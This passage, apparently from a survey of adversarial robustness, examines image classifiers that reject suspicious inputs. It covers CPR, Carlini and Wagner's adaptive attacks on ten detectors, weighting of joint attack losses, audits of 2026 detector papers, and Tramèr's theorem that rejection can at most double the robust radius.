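Chen and colleagues tested each defence at the ε used in training and at a larger one. The table gives robust error with rejection, which counts a rejection as an error only if the image is clean. The base networks were trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The confidence threshold rejects the same share of correctly classified validation images as CPR does.

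| Dataset | ε | No rejection | Confidence threshold | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (training) | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.133 |
| SVHN | 8/255 (training) | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.380 |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (training) | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.781 |

On CIFAR-10 at the training ε, the confidence threshold lowers the error by 1.3 points and CPR lowers it by 8.4. Pang and colleagues also found little gain from a threshold. When their adversarially trained network could reject 5% of its correct answers, accuracy under attack rose from 53.58% to only 57.23% on the images it accepted. Their method multiplies the network's confidence by a learned factor to estimate the probability of the true label. In Chen and colleagues' test at 8/255, this method had an error of 0.512, compared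 with 0.433 for CPR on a network with standard adversarial training.

The theorem explains the large jump on MNIST at ε = 0.4. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker has to cross the boundary within 0.3 to cause an accepted error at 0.4. The base network was trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.3, and its error at that distance was only 0.107. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, subtracting the radius of 0.0055 still leaves the attacker with 14.6/255, far beyond the training ε, so CPR fails on 78.1% of images.

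When every rejection within ε counts as an error, CPR is less accurate than its base network on all three datasets. At the training ε on CIFAR-10, CPR's accuracy falls from 57.1% to at most 45.9%, while the base network scores 48.7%. On SVHN it falls from 62.0% to at most 51.0%, while the base network scores 52.0%. On MNIST it falls from 95.8% to at most 0.4%, while the base network scores 89.3%. The theorem also explains the drop on MNIST. An attacker who can move an image by 0.3 can force a rejection whenever the boundary lies within 0.4, and the base network has no robust accuracy at that distance.

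Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, on small networks. They describe CPR as the first systematic evaluation of such a rule. That description gives little credit to Laidlaw and Feizi, who had already run the margin rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a search at test time, but attacked it less thoroughly.

### What the search costs and where it fails

CPR runs a search on every input, so classifying one CIFAR-10 image takes twelve forward passes and ten backward passes, while CARL or an ordinary network needs only one forward pass. Chen and colleagues kept the search at ten steps because they found that more steps improved robustness only slightly.

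A confidence threshold avoids this drawback, but confidence tracks distance from the boundary only if the network's outputs change gradually as the input changes. Al Makdah and colleagues trained four MNIST classifiers with different limits on how quickly their outputs could change. The least restricted classifier rejected at most 10% of the input space at every threshold up to 0.95, after which the rejected share rose steeply to 100%. For the most restricted classifier, the share rose almost evenly from a threshold of 0.5.

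CPR's main weakness is that its search can miss a different label nearby, in which case CPR accepts an input that it should reject. Laidlaw and Feizi note for the margin rule that finding a different label proves that the boundary is near, but finding none proves nothing unless the search always succeeds when such a label exists. For example, if masked gradients leave PGD with a gradient of zero, the search never leaves x and CPR accepts x. The theorem assumes an exact rule, so its guarantee does not cover CPR as it runs in practice.

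The MNIST results suggest that CPR's search may miss nearby decision boundaries. With an exact rejection rule, CPR's accuracy at ε = 0.4 could not be lower than the base network's true robust accuracy at 0.3, but Chen and colleagues measured 86.7% for CPR and 89.3% for the base network. Either the search missed a nearby boundary on some images, or the attack on the base network missed some errors within 0.3. An attacker can also look for inputs on which the search fails, so Chen and colleagues built attacks that include CPR's search.

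## Attacking the classifier and its rejection rule together

To defeat a classifier that can reject inputs, an attack has to find an image that the classifier both mislabels and accepts. These two conditions often conflict. The classifier mislabels an image just across the decision boundary, but with low confidence, so many rejection rules reject it. Images that the rule accepts often still get their correct label.

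An oblivious attack searches only for an image that the classifier mislabels and ignores the rejection rule. If the rule rejects the result, the tester learns that the rule can detect what this attack produces. Another mislabelled image, perhaps just as close to the original, may still be accepted. A rule can therefore catch nearly every oblivious example even though almost every original image has a mislabelled image nearby that the rule accepts.

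### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone. This is the oblivious attack.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and can make an adaptive attack.
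- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designer trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and tries the results on the real system.

The limited-knowledge test is informative only for a detector that stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one. All the attacks aimed for a chosen wrong label and used the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner method with no limit on distance, so a detector could help mainly by increasing the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified image it accepts.

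Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. One of them, by Metzen and colleagues, is a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. It detected 99% of examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples and rejected 28% of clean images.

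Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used their finding that adversarial examples use the last principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies least, more than clean images do. This is true on MNIST, where the border pixels of a clean digit are nearly always zero and a typical attack makes them slightly positive. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving those components unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images in these components.

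### Detection as an extra class

For a detector with its own network, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an additional class. If the classifier has N classes and logits Z(x), and the detector's logit D(x) is positive for a rejection, the combined function is

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes,

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the class "adversarial".

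Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 5. If D(x) = 0.4, the class "adversarial" gets 7 and wins. If D(x) = −0.4, it gets 3 and the ordinary label stands. So G gives a picture the label t only if the classifier does so *and* the detector accepts it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack can run on G as if it were an ordinary network. (This works only if the largest logit is positive. Otherwise the attacker can add the same constant to all the logits, which leaves the softmax unchanged.)

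Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the additional output on roughly the same scale as the others. Otherwise, the attack might not find a constant c that works for the whole search, which is why earlier attacks on softmax probabilities failed.

For each of four detectors, the table shows how many oblivious examples it caught and the mean ℓ2 distance an attacker needed before and after taking the detector into account.

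| Detector | Dataset | Oblivious examples caught | Distance, no detector | Distance, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adversarial" as an extra class in the network (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate two-class network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
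| Disagreement under dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The attack on Grosse and colleagues' network needed no combined function because the network already had the additional class. This attack and the one on Gong and colleagues' detector both succeeded on every image. The two detectors had caught at least 98% of the oblivious examples, but they increased the distance by only 10% and 13%.

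Hiding the parameters didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Grosse and colleagues' network on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. Between two ordinary networks, it had the same success rate at a mean distance of 5.1.

### When the first adaptive attack fails

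The dropout detector shows why a single failed adaptive attack proves little. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run. The detector runs the network 30 times on the same image and rejects the image if the output probabilities vary too much. It assumes that an adversarial example keeps its wrong label in only some of the runs.

Carlini and Wagner first put this measure of variation into a combined function like G, but the detector still caught 60% of the attack's examples. They traced the failure to the measure itself, which is computed from softmax probabilities and so has the scaling problem that G was designed to avoid.

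Their second attack left out the score and targeted the cause of the disagreement. It fixed several random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and summed their usual margin losses. If all of these networks give the wrong label, further random runs will probably agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, whereas testing with only the first attack would have suggested that the detector works more than half the time.

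Feinman and colleagues' other detector is a distance-based rejection rule. It estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer, and rejects inputs from sparse regions. It was ineffective on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the nearest adversarial examples lay in denser regions than their originals, but on MNIST it caught adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account. For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density, which drops to zero once the image's density exceeds that of half the training images. They ran the attack in two phases, first to get the wrong label and then to get the image accepted, so that each phase could use its own value of the constant c. The mean distance from the originals rose from 2.05 to 3.81, the largest increase on MNIST and enough that people could begin to notice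 the changes.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that none of the ten detectors withstands a perfect-knowledge attack, partly because the changes to CIFAR-10 images remain invisible. However, they call dropout the only detector they did not completely break. It raised the mean ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 to 1.1, about five times the baseline and more than twice the usual cut-off of ε = 0.5, so many of these attacks might not count as successes in a test at that ε. A later minimum-norm attack, or one free to choose the easiest wrong label, would probably find adversarial examples closer to the original images.

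### One weight for two goals

Many adaptive attacks simply add a detector term to the classification loss:

maximise (lead of the wrong label) − λ · (detector score),

where the detector rejects positive scores and λ is a fixed weight. Suppose that an attacker can vary one number u between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the attack alters the picture. The wrong label's lead is 10u − 4, so the classifier errs above u = 0.4. The detector score is 4u − 2.4, so the detector rejects the picture above u = 0.6. Any u between 0.4 and 0.6 is an accepted error.

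If λ is less than 2.5, the weighted sum rises with u, and the attack ends at u = 1, where the label is wrong but the detector rejects the image. If λ is greater than 2.5, the attack ends at u = 0, where the detector accepts the image but the label is correct. For a second image with a steeper detector score, 8u − 4.8, the threshold is λ = 1.25. With λ = 2, the attack fails on the first image because the detector rejects the result, and on the second because the label is still correct, although for both images some values of u give a wrong label that the detector accepts.

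The usual remedy is to repeat the attack with several values of λ and keep any success. That helps when different images need different weights, but in this example it finds nothing, since every λ except 2.5 sends the search to one end, and at 2.5 the sum is flat. Capping both terms does work:

minimise max(4 − 10u, 0) + λ · max(4u − 2.4, 0).

This loss is zero everywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, for any positive λ, because each term stays at zero once the attack has met that term's goal. The Carlini–Wagner margin with κ = 0 and the density penalty are both capped in this way, but cross-entropy is not.

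Bryniarski and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 with orthogonal projected gradient descent. At each step, the attack works only on the goal it has not yet met, and it removes from that goal's gradient the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose the direction that most increases the wrong label's lead is a = (1, 0), and the direction that most improves evasion is b = (−0.8, 0.6). They partly oppose each other, since a·b = −0.8. If the detector's gradient is ten times as long as the classifier's, their sum is a + 10b = (−7, 6), and following it *reduces* the wrong label's lead. The orthogonal step is

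a − (a·b)b = (0.36, 0.48).

This step still increases the lead, and because it is perpendicular to b, a small step leaves evasion unchanged. The length of the detector's gradient no longer matters, and the attacker doesn't have to choose λ. The method can still stall if a and b point in exactly opposite directions, as in the one-number example, because nothing is left after the projection. A simpler version that switches between the goals without projecting would succeed there, because it would increase u only until the label changed.

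None of these methods helps if part of the detector has no usable gradient. The attacker then needs a differentiable stand-in, such as the backward pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against the staircase function. Some defences appear to need a stand-in but don't. One of the ten detectors blurs the picture by averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels, which removed 80% of the wrong labels that an oblivious attack had produced. But the blur is equivalent to one more layer of the network, so Carlini and Wagner could compute its gradient exactly, and their attack then succeeded without any increase in distance from the original picture.

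### Forcing a rejection and forcing an error

Chen and colleagues needed stand-ins to attack consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), the defence that searches around each input for a different label. Let T(x) be the point where that search ends. CPR accepts x if the network gives x and T(x) the same label. Because T is the result of many gradient steps, it has no simple formula, so the attack uses the backward pass approximation to estimate its gradient.

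Their score depends on both the nearest rejected inputs and the accepted errors, so they built separate attacks for the two. The main attack for accepted errors tries each wrong class j in turn and looks within ε for the input x″ that maximises

log hⱼ(x″) + log hⱼ(T(x″)),

where hⱼ is the network's probability for class j. The sum is the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If they are 0.95 and 0.1, the product is only 0.095, so high confidence at x″ cannot make up for a different label at T(x″). If the product exceeds ½, both probabilities must too, and CPR accepts the error. Chen and colleagues get both goals into one loss in this way without choosing a weight.

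To force rejections, one of their attacks maximises the *difference* of the two logarithms, so that class j is likely at x′ and unlikely at T(x′). However, a fall from 0.1 to 0.001 scores higher than a fall from 0.6 to 0.2, although only the second must change the label. The attack uses this score to choose its final result from among the classes, so it may discard an input that CPR would have rejected. A simpler attack lowers the network's highest probability at x′. CPR's search then lowers it further, which probably changes the label. This attack ignores T, but Chen and colleagues found that it was usually the strongest for forcing rejections.

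The final test runs all the attacks with several settings, along with some existing attacks, and counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

The same approach lowered the measured robustness of CCAT, which rejects inputs with low confidence. The attack only has to find an input that CCAT mislabels with high confidence, because high confidence also gets the input accepted.

| Dataset and ε | Error of CCAT, Stutz and colleagues | Error of CCAT, Chen and colleagues |
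|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.4% | 16.8% |
| SVHN, about 8/255 | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 68.4% | 72.3% |

These pairs are not strictly comparable, because the networks and thresholds differ and Chen and colleagues also count clean images that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The earlier comparison, on a single MNIST network at ε = 0.4, is better controlled. There, the ensemble lowered CCAT's robust accuracy with rejection by almost ten percentage points more than the older kind of attack did.

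Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the older attack, a version of projected gradient descent with backtracking, which keeps a step only if it improves the objective. CCAT is designed to spread probability evenly around each image, which can make the objective so flat that such a search easily gets stuck. The newer attack also targets each wrong class separately, so a poor initial choice of class matters less. This explanation fits the earlier finding that CCAT's measured error depended heavily on restarts, though it is an inference from how the attacks work. There is no evidence that the ensemble finds every error, and it includes no unbounded attack that could help check this.

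### How detector papers of 2026 run adaptive tests

Three detector papers from June, October and November 2026 include an attack on the classifier and detector together, a test that many papers in 2017 lacked. The new tests vary greatly in what they can show.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images rather than a single one. It compares the batch's features in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of a reference set of clean images. One statistic measures how widely the features spread, and another measures how they change when the tester adds random noise to the images. A permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the two sets, sets a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

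The adaptive attack increases the cross-entropy loss while reducing the detector's statistic, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of ε = 4/255. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that each test flagged.

| Test | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Reaction to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
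| Both combined (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The adaptive attack nearly defeats the spread statistic on small batches, which the ordinary attack alone would not have revealed. USAD holds up much better, but the attack on it has to balance the classification loss and both statistics in one objective. A tester could check that attack by running USAD on the images made against each statistic alone. The 4/255 limit is half the usual ε for CIFAR-10, and a larger ε would give the attacker more room to satisfy all three goals. The percentages also don't show how many of the adapted images still fooled the classifier.

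An attacker can also mix fewer adversarial images into each batch. When 10 of 50 images were adversarial, USAD flagged only 35.0% of batches, even under the ordinary attack. These results support using USAD to monitor a stream of inputs for attacks that make many of them adversarial. They provide little evidence about robust accuracy with rejection, because an alarm for a batch does not identify which images to reject.

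Detectors that judge single images face a harder task. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, take a detector trained on one network's inner layers and adapt it to a replacement network. They test it on three datasets with four bounded attacks at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, and each attack maximises

classification loss − log(1 + eʳ),

where r is the detector's logit and both terms have a weight of 1. They report an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network.

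Three of the four attacks use cross-entropy as the classification loss, which has no upper limit. Moving r from −1 to 1 raises the detector's probability of "adversarial" from 27% to 73% and lowers the attack's objective by 1. Lowering the correct label's probability from 1% to 0.37% raises the objective by the same amount, even if the classifier already mislabels the image. The attack can therefore replace an error that the detector accepts with a more extreme one that it rejects. The reported results are consistent with this explanation, since the classifier is right on only 9.0% of the attacked images but the detector still detects most of them.

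Another warning sign is that a 100-step attack left the detector with an AUC of 0.912, while the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced it to 0.836. More steps should make evasion easier. The AUC may be lower for the one-step attack because it failed to fool the classifier more often, and images that keep their correct label can look cleaner to the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report the share of images that are both misclassified and accepted, which is needed to settle this. They report a detection accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed threshold. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's two error rates add up to 58.4%. With a clean error of 15.0%, Tramèr's bound then guarantees a robust accuracy with rejection of only 26.6%, and only if no stronger attack exists.

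*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), by the same two researchers, gives a further reason for doubt. It keeps the classifier fixed and adds a second network, the verifier, which rejects a picture if it gives too little probability to the classifier's label. The researchers train the verifier on examples designed to fool both networks. Without this adaptive training, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, so it rated nearly every adversarial example as cleaner than nearly every clean image. Four standard detectors did no better than 3.03%. GraphRectify trains its detector only on attacks against the classifier, so an AUC of 0.877 under a strong adaptive attack would be surprising.

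For the verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts:

| Dataset | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner style, ℓ2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

They check that every example reaches its target label and respects the limit, which is good practice. They don't give the weights of the evaluation attacks, and all the attacks are bounded, including Carlini–Wagner, which is limited to an ℓ2 distance of 3.0. That limit is generous for small images. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1.74, so the ℓ2 ball contains the entire ℓ∞ ball. On full-size STL-10 images, which are 96 by 96 pixels, the same change gives a distance of 5.2, which may explain why the ℓ2 attack does worse there.

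The bypass rate leaves out failed attacks and clean mistakes, so it isn't a robust error. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabels 6.6% of clean images, and the attacks reached their target on at least 96.4% of the rest. Together with the bypass rate, these figures suggest a robust error with rejection of roughly 58% at 8/255, before counting clean rejections. An attacker who could choose the easiest of the nine wrong labels would do better. For comparison, Chen and colleagues measured 50.0% for an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold. The verifier's advantage is in ordinary accuracy, since the classifier labels 93.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.4% for Stutz and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

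The clean results help explain why so many attacks get past the verifier. The verifier mislabels 14.3% of clean images, and on at least 7.7% the classifier is right and the verifier is wrong. The rule rejects only 5.55%, so it must accept some images that the verifier labels differently from the classifier. An attack can therefore succeed without making the verifier's top label match the classifier's. The activation patterns in the paper's title, which make the training examples resemble the target class internally, didn't help detection. Without them, the bypass rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.1%, though the verifier labelled fewer clean images correctly.

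### A reporting procedure

The following steps would have exposed most of the problems in these cases:

1. **Fix the rule first.** Set the threshold on separate clean images and report the false rejection rate on all clean test images. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the detection rate at a false rejection rate of 1%, so that detectors can be compared.
2. **Run a strong oblivious attack.** Include confident examples, made with a high κ. If the rule fails here, the harder tests are unnecessary. If it passes, they are still necessary.
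3. **Attack both parts together.** State the loss, the weights, the number of steps and any differentiable stand-ins. Cap each term, try several weights, and add an attack that needs no weight. For each image, keep the worst result from all the attacks.
4. **Remove the limit on distance.** Against any useful classifier, the joint attack should then succeed on every image. Plant errors within ε as well, to check that the search works.
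5. **Count joint successes over the whole test set.** Run the saved picture through the complete classifier, check its distance from the original, and count it only if the classifier accepts and mislabels it. An AUC or a bypass rate can accompany this figure but cannot replace it.
6. **Search separately for rejections.** Report robust accuracy with rejections counted as errors as well as without, and give the distances at which the attack forced them.
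7. **Publish the code and the adversarial examples.** Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the designers had not released the code.

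## What theory says rejection can gain

Attacks can show that a classifier is less robust than its designers believed, but they can't show how robust a classifier with rejection could be at best. Tramèr derived that limit for attackers who must stay within ε of the original image. If computing time doesn't matter, some classifier without rejection can reach the same robust accuracy at ε/2 that a classifier with rejection reaches at ε, so rejection can at most double the perturbation size at which a given robust accuracy is possible.

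### From a classifier with rejection to one without

Let f be a classifier that can reject, with a robust error with rejection of β at ε. Tramèr uses f to build a second classifier, g, which always returns a label. Given an input x′, g does the following:

1. If f accepts x′, g returns the label that f gives it.
2. If f rejects x′, g searches the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives to that input.
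3. If f rejects all of them, g returns a random label.

The theorem is that g has robust error of at most β at ε/2. The proof starts with an image x on which f does not fail. By definition, f labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. The attacker moves x to some x′ at most ε/2 away.

- If f accepts x′, its label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x.
- If f rejects x′ and g finds an accepted input x″, then by the triangle inequality ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ ‖x″ − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The label of x″ is therefore correct too.
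- The third step never happens, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and f accepts it.

So g can fail only on images where f already failed. It also keeps f's accuracy on clean images, since it copies every label f gives.

The single-pixel classifier from the section on decision boundaries illustrates the search. It answers "dark" below 0.45 and "light" above 0.55, and rejects everything in between. For an original of brightness 0.58, the nearest input that it accepts and gets wrong is 0.13 away, so the classifier is robust with rejection at ε = 0.12. If an attacker darkens the pixel by 0.06, to 0.52, the classifier rejects it. The search then covers 0.46 to 0.58, where the only accepted inputs are "light", so g correctly answers "light".

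Tramèr compares this construction to error-correcting codes. For example, a sender might transmit 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither codeword. But choosing the nearest codeword recovers the message only if noise flipped a single bit. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Here, clean pictures correspond to codewords, and g's search corresponds to choosing the nearest one.

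The proof relies only on the triangle inequality, so it applies to the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. It does not apply to adversarial patches, where the attacker may change any pixels inside one small area, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy that inequality.

Known limits on classifiers also carry over to classifiers with rejection, as long as they hold even for slow classifiers. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can have a robust error below β at ε, then no classifier with rejection and the same clean accuracy can have one below β at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the second radius as ε/2, which appears to be a slip, since the theorem supports only 2ε.) Results on how many training images robustness requires carry over too, but results on how much computation it takes to learn a robust classifier do not.

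### The converse and its price

Tramèr also proves the other direction. If a classifier g never rejects and has a robust error of β at ε/2, then adding the margin rule with a radius of ε/2 gives a classifier f whose robust error with rejection at ε is at most β.

This is the argument behind consistent prediction-based rejection, with r = ε/2. If f accepts x′ with a wrong label, g gives the same wrong label to the midpoint between x and x′, which is within ε/2 of x.

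Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, which is too broad, because under some distances two points may have no midpoint. The three-bit code is a counterexample. A receiver who picks the nearest codeword withstands one flip, and so every change within a distance of 1.5. The theorem would then imply that a detector exists that is safe up to a distance of 3, but three flips turn 000 into 111, which the detector accepts. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a midpoint always exists.

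The two directions affect clean accuracy differently. The rule that turns g into f rejects every clean image within ε/2 of the boundary, so clean accuracy falls to g's *robust* accuracy at ε/2. Laidlaw and Feizi's margin rule lost clean accuracy in this way on CIFAR-10.

Together, the theorems mean that the best possible robust accuracy with rejection at ε equals the best possible robust accuracy without it at ε/2. The gain from rejection at ε is therefore the drop in the best possible robust accuracy without rejection between ε/2 and ε. Nobody knows the size of that drop, but the best classifiers of 2022 give an idea of it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Tramèr measured 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255, so rejection could have added six points at 4/255. Under ℓ2, accuracy fell much more steeply, from 66% at a distance of 0.85 to 36% at 1.35 and 10% at 2.0. Accuracy at 1.0 was therefore at least 36%,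 so rejection could have added at least 26 points at 2.0.

MNIST under ℓ∞ offers the largest gain. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier that must answer gives that picture a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. Rejection lets a classifier refuse the picture instead. Tramèr measured 94% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.25, so a slow margin rule built on that network could reach about 94% at ε = 0.5.

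### Checking fourteen published detectors

Testers can use the theorem to judge a claim before anyone has attacked the defence. Tramèr compares two hypothetical CIFAR-10 defences. One is claimed to reach 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 without rejection, and the other 90% at 8/255 with rejection. Researchers would doubt the first claim immediately because the best known figure was 79%. The second is harder to judge directly because few detectors have survived long enough to serve as a baseline, but by the theorem it implies the first.

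He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only detection rates, he converted them into a robust accuracy using his bound, which the section on scoring describes. The table has 16 rows because it lists two of the detectors on two datasets each.

| Dataset and norm | ε | Claimed with rejection at ε (at least) | Best known without rejection at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
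| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
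| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier more robust than any known at the time. For example, the detector by Miller and colleagues had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. It would therefore yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the 14 papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

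Tramèr describes the implied robustness as "far beyond" the state of the art, which is too strong for the three detectors that exceed it by only two to seven points. However, the real gaps are probably larger than the table shows, because the claimed figures are lower bounds and he tested each comparison classifier with only one attack, which may overstate its robust accuracy.

Direct attacks support the verdict where both exist. The claim of 81% at 20/255 was made for a Mahalanobis detector. A detector of this type gave almost no protection in Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, at less than half that radius. The claim of 99% on MNIST was made for the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which Athalye and colleagues later broke on CIFAR-10.

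The MNIST claim at 8.9 is implausible even without the theorem, because an image of a digit typically has genuine images of other digits within that distance. Suppose a 4 and a 9 lie within 8.9 of each other. To be robust on the 4, the classifier must not accept the 9 as a 9, so it has to reject or mislabel the 9 even when it is a clean image. A detector could score 74% only if a small group of rejected or mislabelled images served as the neighbours of nearly all the others.

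Classifiers have improved since 2022, but the highest of the three RobustBench results listed in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* is still about ten points below what two of the old detector claims imply on CIFAR-10. The claims of 81% at an ℓ∞ radius of 20/255 and 80% at 26/255 imply classifiers with those accuracies at 10/255 and 13/255, and therefore at least as high at the usual radius of 8/255. The listed result at 8/255 is 71.1%. That network was trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, according to the copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, whereas Tramèr compared the detectors only with classifiers trained without external data.

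A claim that passes the check may still be wrong, because the check only catches results above the best known curve. A weak attack can inflate a figure from 20% to 60% and still leave it below that curve. Chen and colleagues' result for consistent prediction-based rejection, 57.1% at 8/255, passes easily, but the evidence for it still comes from the attacks they ran.

### Certified defences

A practical version of the converse construction uses a certified classifier and rejects any input for which it can't prove that the label stays the same nearby. This rejects more inputs than necessary, because the proof can fail even when the label does stay the same.

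Certified figures don't depend on the strength of an attack, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Tramèr set the certified classifier with the best results against a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞:

| Radius | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | not given |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | not given | 32% |

The detector's 37% at 8/255 is close to the classifier's 39% at 4/255, and the detector's 32% at 16/255 is even closer to the classifier's 33% at 8/255. This fits the factor of two. But at the same radius of 8/255, rejection gains only four points, because doubling the radius lowers certified accuracy only slightly.

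The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tramèr points out that extra computation clearly helps to certify a classifier, because a program given enough time could check every input in the ball. So it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier beat the best fast one.

The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) also depends on the robustness of the classifier beneath it. It uses the classifier's margin and a limit on how quickly the classifier's outputs can change. Detection improved when the classifier's training included adversarial examples or Gaussian noise, even though the detector stayed the same. The paper's certified rate is the share of an attack's successful adversarial examples that the detector both rejects and certifies, so it isn't comparable with the robust accuracies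 in the table.

### The objection that the classifier is too slow

For a deep network, g's search for an accepted input is a hard optimisation problem that nobody can solve exactly. One could object that the audit then proves little, since a robust classifier that no one can run is not much of a breakthrough. People already assume that robust classifiers exist, because human vision seems to be one.

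Tramèr replies that the theorem proves the classifier exists and also gives an explicit recipe for it, which needs no training images beyond those used for the detector. He knows of no method that uses unlimited computing time to build a more robust classifier from the same data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new images. For one artificial problem with Gaussian classes, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness takes more data, however much computation is available. The extra time that g uses is also spent only on labelling inputs, not on training a better network.

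This is a good reason to doubt the detectors, but it doesn't prove that they fail. The picture service with digital signatures, mentioned in the section on scoring, is an exception. Every practical attack on that classifier fails, because an attacker who can't forge a signature can't get an altered picture accepted. But this doesn't yield a robust classifier, because the theorem counts every input in the ball. That includes altered pictures with valid signatures, which exist and which g's exhaustive search would find, though no attacker could find them in practice. A detector could in principle be safe because its errors are too hard to find. This is unlikely to explain the audited detectors' results, since Tramèr describes many of them as simple statistical tests on a network's features.

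A tester can also run the construction approximately, by replacing the exhaustive search with an ordinary gradient search. If the search starts within ε/2 of the original and finds an accepted input with the wrong label, that input is an accepted error within ε of the original and disproves robustness on that image. If the search finds nothing, the tester learns little.

### Attackers with no distance limit

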